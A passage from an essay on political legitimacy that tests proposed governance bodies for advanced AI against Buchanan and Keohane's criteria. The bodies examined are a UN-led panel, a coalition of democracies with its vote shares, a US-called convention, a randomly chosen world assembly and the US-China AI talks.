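- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery.
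- *Comparative benefit*: it provides goods that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- *Institutional integrity*: it does roughly what it claims to do. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq did not, since more than half the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges.
- *Epistemic virtues*: it gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, justifies its policies in public, and lets people challenge its goals and whom it answers to.

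An institution may fall short on one of the middle three and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Buchanan and Keohane are stricter about secrecy. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car.

They did not write about a global reflection, so applying their standard to one is a reconstruction. The institutions they had in mind seldom use force, and their members can change course later, which lock-in would prevent. An institution that made its decisions permanent would fail the fifth criterion however well it met the others. In this reconstruction, then, nobody has a right to lock anything in, and a convener could at most have a right to make rules that people can still revise.

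### Whose consent counts

The first criterion gives Kazanistan no say, because its government's refusal would not count against the institution. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government can only pass on legitimacy it has. Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate human rights, so when they consent, "there is no legitimacy to transfer".

This is convincing about a junta that tortures its critics, but Kazanistan respects human rights and consults its members. To discount its consent, Buchanan and Keohane would have to show that only democracies can be legitimate. Rawls denies this, and their argument about human rights violations does not establish it. A Rawlsian could amend the criterion to require the consent of decent peoples too, which non-liberal peoples would find easier to accept. But someone would have to judge which states qualify, and Förster's classification of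 Oman as decent shows how debatable those judgements can be.

Buchanan and Keohane also see a problem with relying on the consent of democracies. Elected governments answer to their own voters and may ignore foreigners, and because democracies tend to be richer, giving weight to their consent could hurt the world's poorest people. Also, because 74% of humanity lives under autocracies, the consent of every democracy would cover only about a quarter of the people a reflection might bind.

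Their remedy is to have campaigners, researchers and other outsiders monitor the institution and publicize whom it harms. Closed autocracies seldom tolerate such groups, so the remedy is often least available to people whose governments have no say under the first criterion.

One alternative is to require the consent of every state, which would give weak states some protection against strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reject this requirement because it would give tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than from those acting outside it. That is plausible for trade, but an institution that controlled superintelligent AI might be as dangerous to weak states as any government acting alone.

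The other main alternative is democratic control in which every individual has an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane think this is not feasible, because there is no worldwide public that regularly discusses common problems, and a federation built from existing states would inherit their defects. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) gives another reason for doubt. People in different countries are not yet so interdependent that justice between them requires a common legal order that greatly reduces sovereignty.

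That could change if one decision about AI settled everyone's future. People would then have a much stronger claim to an equal say, but there might still be no institutions for exercising it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply a more democratic standard to AI than Buchanan and Keohane's. They argue that people who write about AI governance often judge it by its outcomes and neglect who makes the decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much of existing global AI governance lacks important features it needs to be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane could accept a body that served democratic values without giving people votes, at least for now.

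### A body led by the United Nations

The UN has the best claim to include non-liberal states, because nearly all of them already belong to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. It scheduled the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Saudi Arabia may attend on the same terms as Sweden, regardless of its human rights record.

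The Dialogue can be so open partly because it has little power. It covers only non-military uses of AI, and its participants exchange views without making binding decisions. Even so, the United States voted against the list of experts for the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

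If most democracies supported a stronger UN body, it could meet Buchanan and Keohane's first criterion without the United States. Comparative benefit would be harder to show, because a body that the leading AI power ignored could not do much. If the body depended on the Security Council, any of the five permanent members could block it. Buchanan and Keohane note that in 2003 Libya chaired the UN's Human Rights Commission, whose members included notorious abusers. A body with such members might have trouble claiming to protect the people they persecute.

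The UN is less open to people than to governments. Campaign groups need accreditation, which a committee of governments controls. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which opposes caste discrimination, waited from 2008 to 2022 for accreditation, largely because India kept sending it more questions. India holds competitive elections, so including only democracies would not have solved this problem.

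### A coalition of democracies

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill describes a coalition that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. His preferred model is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as an international partnership to run communications satellites. He calls the note work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and says he does not plan to pursue this line of research.

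This coalition might settle much of the outcome of a reflection without exactly convening one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. Whoever chose the AI's values would greatly influence what humanity could later decide.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and probably the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the semiconductor industry. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. MacAskill prefers democracies because he thinks they are more likely to engage in "extensive moral reflection, compromise and trade". He also thinks each member would demand checks on the others, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

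The argument about checks is stronger. The claim about reflection is plausible, since people reflect better when they can speak freely, but the note offers no evidence for it. Nine rich countries might also reflect at length on questions their own citizens consider open and never ask whether law should follow revelation.

*AGI and World Government* defends leaving most countries out partly by comparing how many people would be represented. Going from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But population is a poor measure of moral diversity, since a thousand people from around the world could hold a wider range of views about God and the family than a hundred million Americans. The nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, roughly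 9% of humanity, and none has a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist majority.

The same note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a stronger reason to have a constitution that a worldwide majority cannot easily abolish than to deny most of that majority a vote.

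MacAskill calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

MacAskill's list of founding countries depends on power as well as democracy. The Netherlands is a founder because of its place in the chip industry, while Denmark, which is just as democratic, is not. Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but he leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Countries outside the project can be "in good standing", and receive some of the profits, if they don't attack members or train very large models without permission, whether or not they respect human rights.

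### Counting the coalition's votes

Votes in the coalition would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include limits on the AI's values, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing, and changes to the treaty.

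The founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds. Countries outside the founding group could hold at most 33% between them, so they could not block a major decision if the founders agreed, even if China bought every share on sale.

Whether all countries other than the United States could block a decision depends on who buys the 23%. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, companies receive profits from their shares but no votes. It is less clear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft makes votes proportional to shares, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. If only shares with votes count towards the total, there are four main possibilities:

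| Who buys the 23% | Do reserved shares carry votes? | US votes | Votes of all other countries | Could the others block a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 48% | Yes |
| Countries | No | 58% | 42% | Yes |
| Companies | Yes | 68% | 32% | No |
| Companies | No | 78% | 22% | No |

Companies could produce this result without buying everything. If the reserved shares carry no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds once companies hold 12 of the 23 points, since it then has 52 of 78 votes. The treaty could avoid this by measuring two-thirds against all shares, including those without votes. The United States would then stay at 52% and always need allies.

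In the main text of his note, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. This would protect founders such as Canada from the United States, but it would not protect non-founders such as Brazil or Kazanistan.

By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the coalition begins with the consent of only nine democracies. Others could join, but a country that lost its good standing would be shut out of trade in AI. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak democracies join the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would hurt them so much. Staying out of the coalition could hurt them far more. The coalition would promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, which would help it meet the human rights criterion, but outsiders could not enforce the promise.

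The best argument for the coalition is that it would do more good than the alternatives. MacAskill thinks a large lead over rivals would let the coalition slow down when AI became dangerous. But he admits that it is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that leaving China out could cause a race or a conflict.

Integrity and openness would be harder to achieve. The coalition would claim to develop AI for all humanity while its founders controlled every major decision. It would also guard its models closely against theft by states, which is sensible but would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the AI was secretly loyal to one government. The coalition could still publish the AI's intended values and let independent inspectors test it.

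MacAskill treats the arrangement as temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That is an important point in its favour, provided the founders are still willing to renegotiate when they may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

### A convention called by the leading power

In a separate note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that the United States call a convention just before AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically:

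1. A panel of experts decides, with the help of technical benchmarks, that this point has arrived.
2. The United States pauses its most advanced AI development for one month, as it has promised in advance.
3. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression, such as stealing AI models.
4. The delegates help to draft treaties on subjects such as AI, space resources, new weapons and the rights of digital beings.

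The delegates would provide input, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He compares this to the creation of the UN, whose charter he says the United States wrote almost entirely. He considered giving other countries more power but judged that this would make the plan much less feasible.

The timing is clever because the leading power would still have something to fear from everyone else. The convention could also agree to delay claims on space, which would leave more for a later reflection to decide. But under Buchanan and Keohane's first criterion, attending would not amount to consent. Democracies would have to be free to reject the treaties afterwards, and the treaties would need to protect basic human rights in countries that had little influence over the text.

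A month is also very short for the scrutiny their standard requires. Kazanistan's delegates would have to take a draft home and put it through their whole consultation hierarchy. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 needed almost four months, even though they came from only twelve states that shared a language and a recent war, and later generations could amend what they wrote. MacAskill allows for an extension. Without one, the convention could more easily justify temporary rules than a settlement of who owns the stars.

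If the United States promised a joint decision and then imposed its own draft, the convention would fail the test of integrity. Telling the other countries that their role was advisory would avoid the deception, but the convention would still be unfair.

### A world assembly chosen by lot

A lottery would give each person an equal chance of taking part, and no one would have to decide whether that person's government was decent. If an assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 740 members would come from autocracies. The Global Assembly of 2021 suggests that such people can deliberate together online, though it does not show how freely they speak.

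An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would usually include no one from a given small tradition. There are about 410,000 Amish among some 8.2 billion people, so the chance that at least one would be selected is about 5%. Organizers could reserve seats for small groups, but then someone would have to choose which groups get them.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A randomly chosen group learns and changes its mind, while the rest of the public does not. If the group's decisions are binding, everyone else must defer blindly to strangers they did not choose and cannot remove. A shepherd in Kazanistan might have had the same chance of selection as everyone else, but that gives her no reason to accept a conclusion she thinks insults God.

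An assembly would also lack the consent of democratic states unless they created it, and it could not enforce anything by itself, so it would do badly on comparative benefit if it tried to rule. It might do very well on openness, because it could publish its reasons and a later assembly could reconsider its decisions. This suits it to a different role, as one of the outside critics Buchanan and Keohane want. It could question a coalition or UN body in public, put neglected subjects on the agenda and demand a reply, as long as the organizers did not let the coalition or UN body choose the assembly's members or questions.

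### Who is talking now

The most important talks on advanced AI involve only two governments. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

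China and the US had already held a first round of AI talks within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

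Six days later the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, and said AI must always stay under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments set their next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

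The AI incident channel planned by the US and China is far from a discussion of humanity's values. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two governments to arrange warnings about dangerous incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI.

China's consent would not count under Buchanan and Keohane's first criterion, and its National People's Congress falls short of Rawls's guidelines for consultation on sensitive subjects. China takes part in these talks because it can build advanced AI. Brazil, a democracy, has no seat in them, nor would Rawls's imagined Kazanistan have one.

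Admitting states by power is reasonable for an incident channel, which has to include the states most likely to cause or suffer a serious accident. It would be much harder to defend if two governments admitted on that basis divided up space or chose the values of superintelligent AI for everyone. It also gives other states a bad incentive. Kazanistan might gain admission by building a large enough AI programme, but opening its highest offices to Christians would not help.
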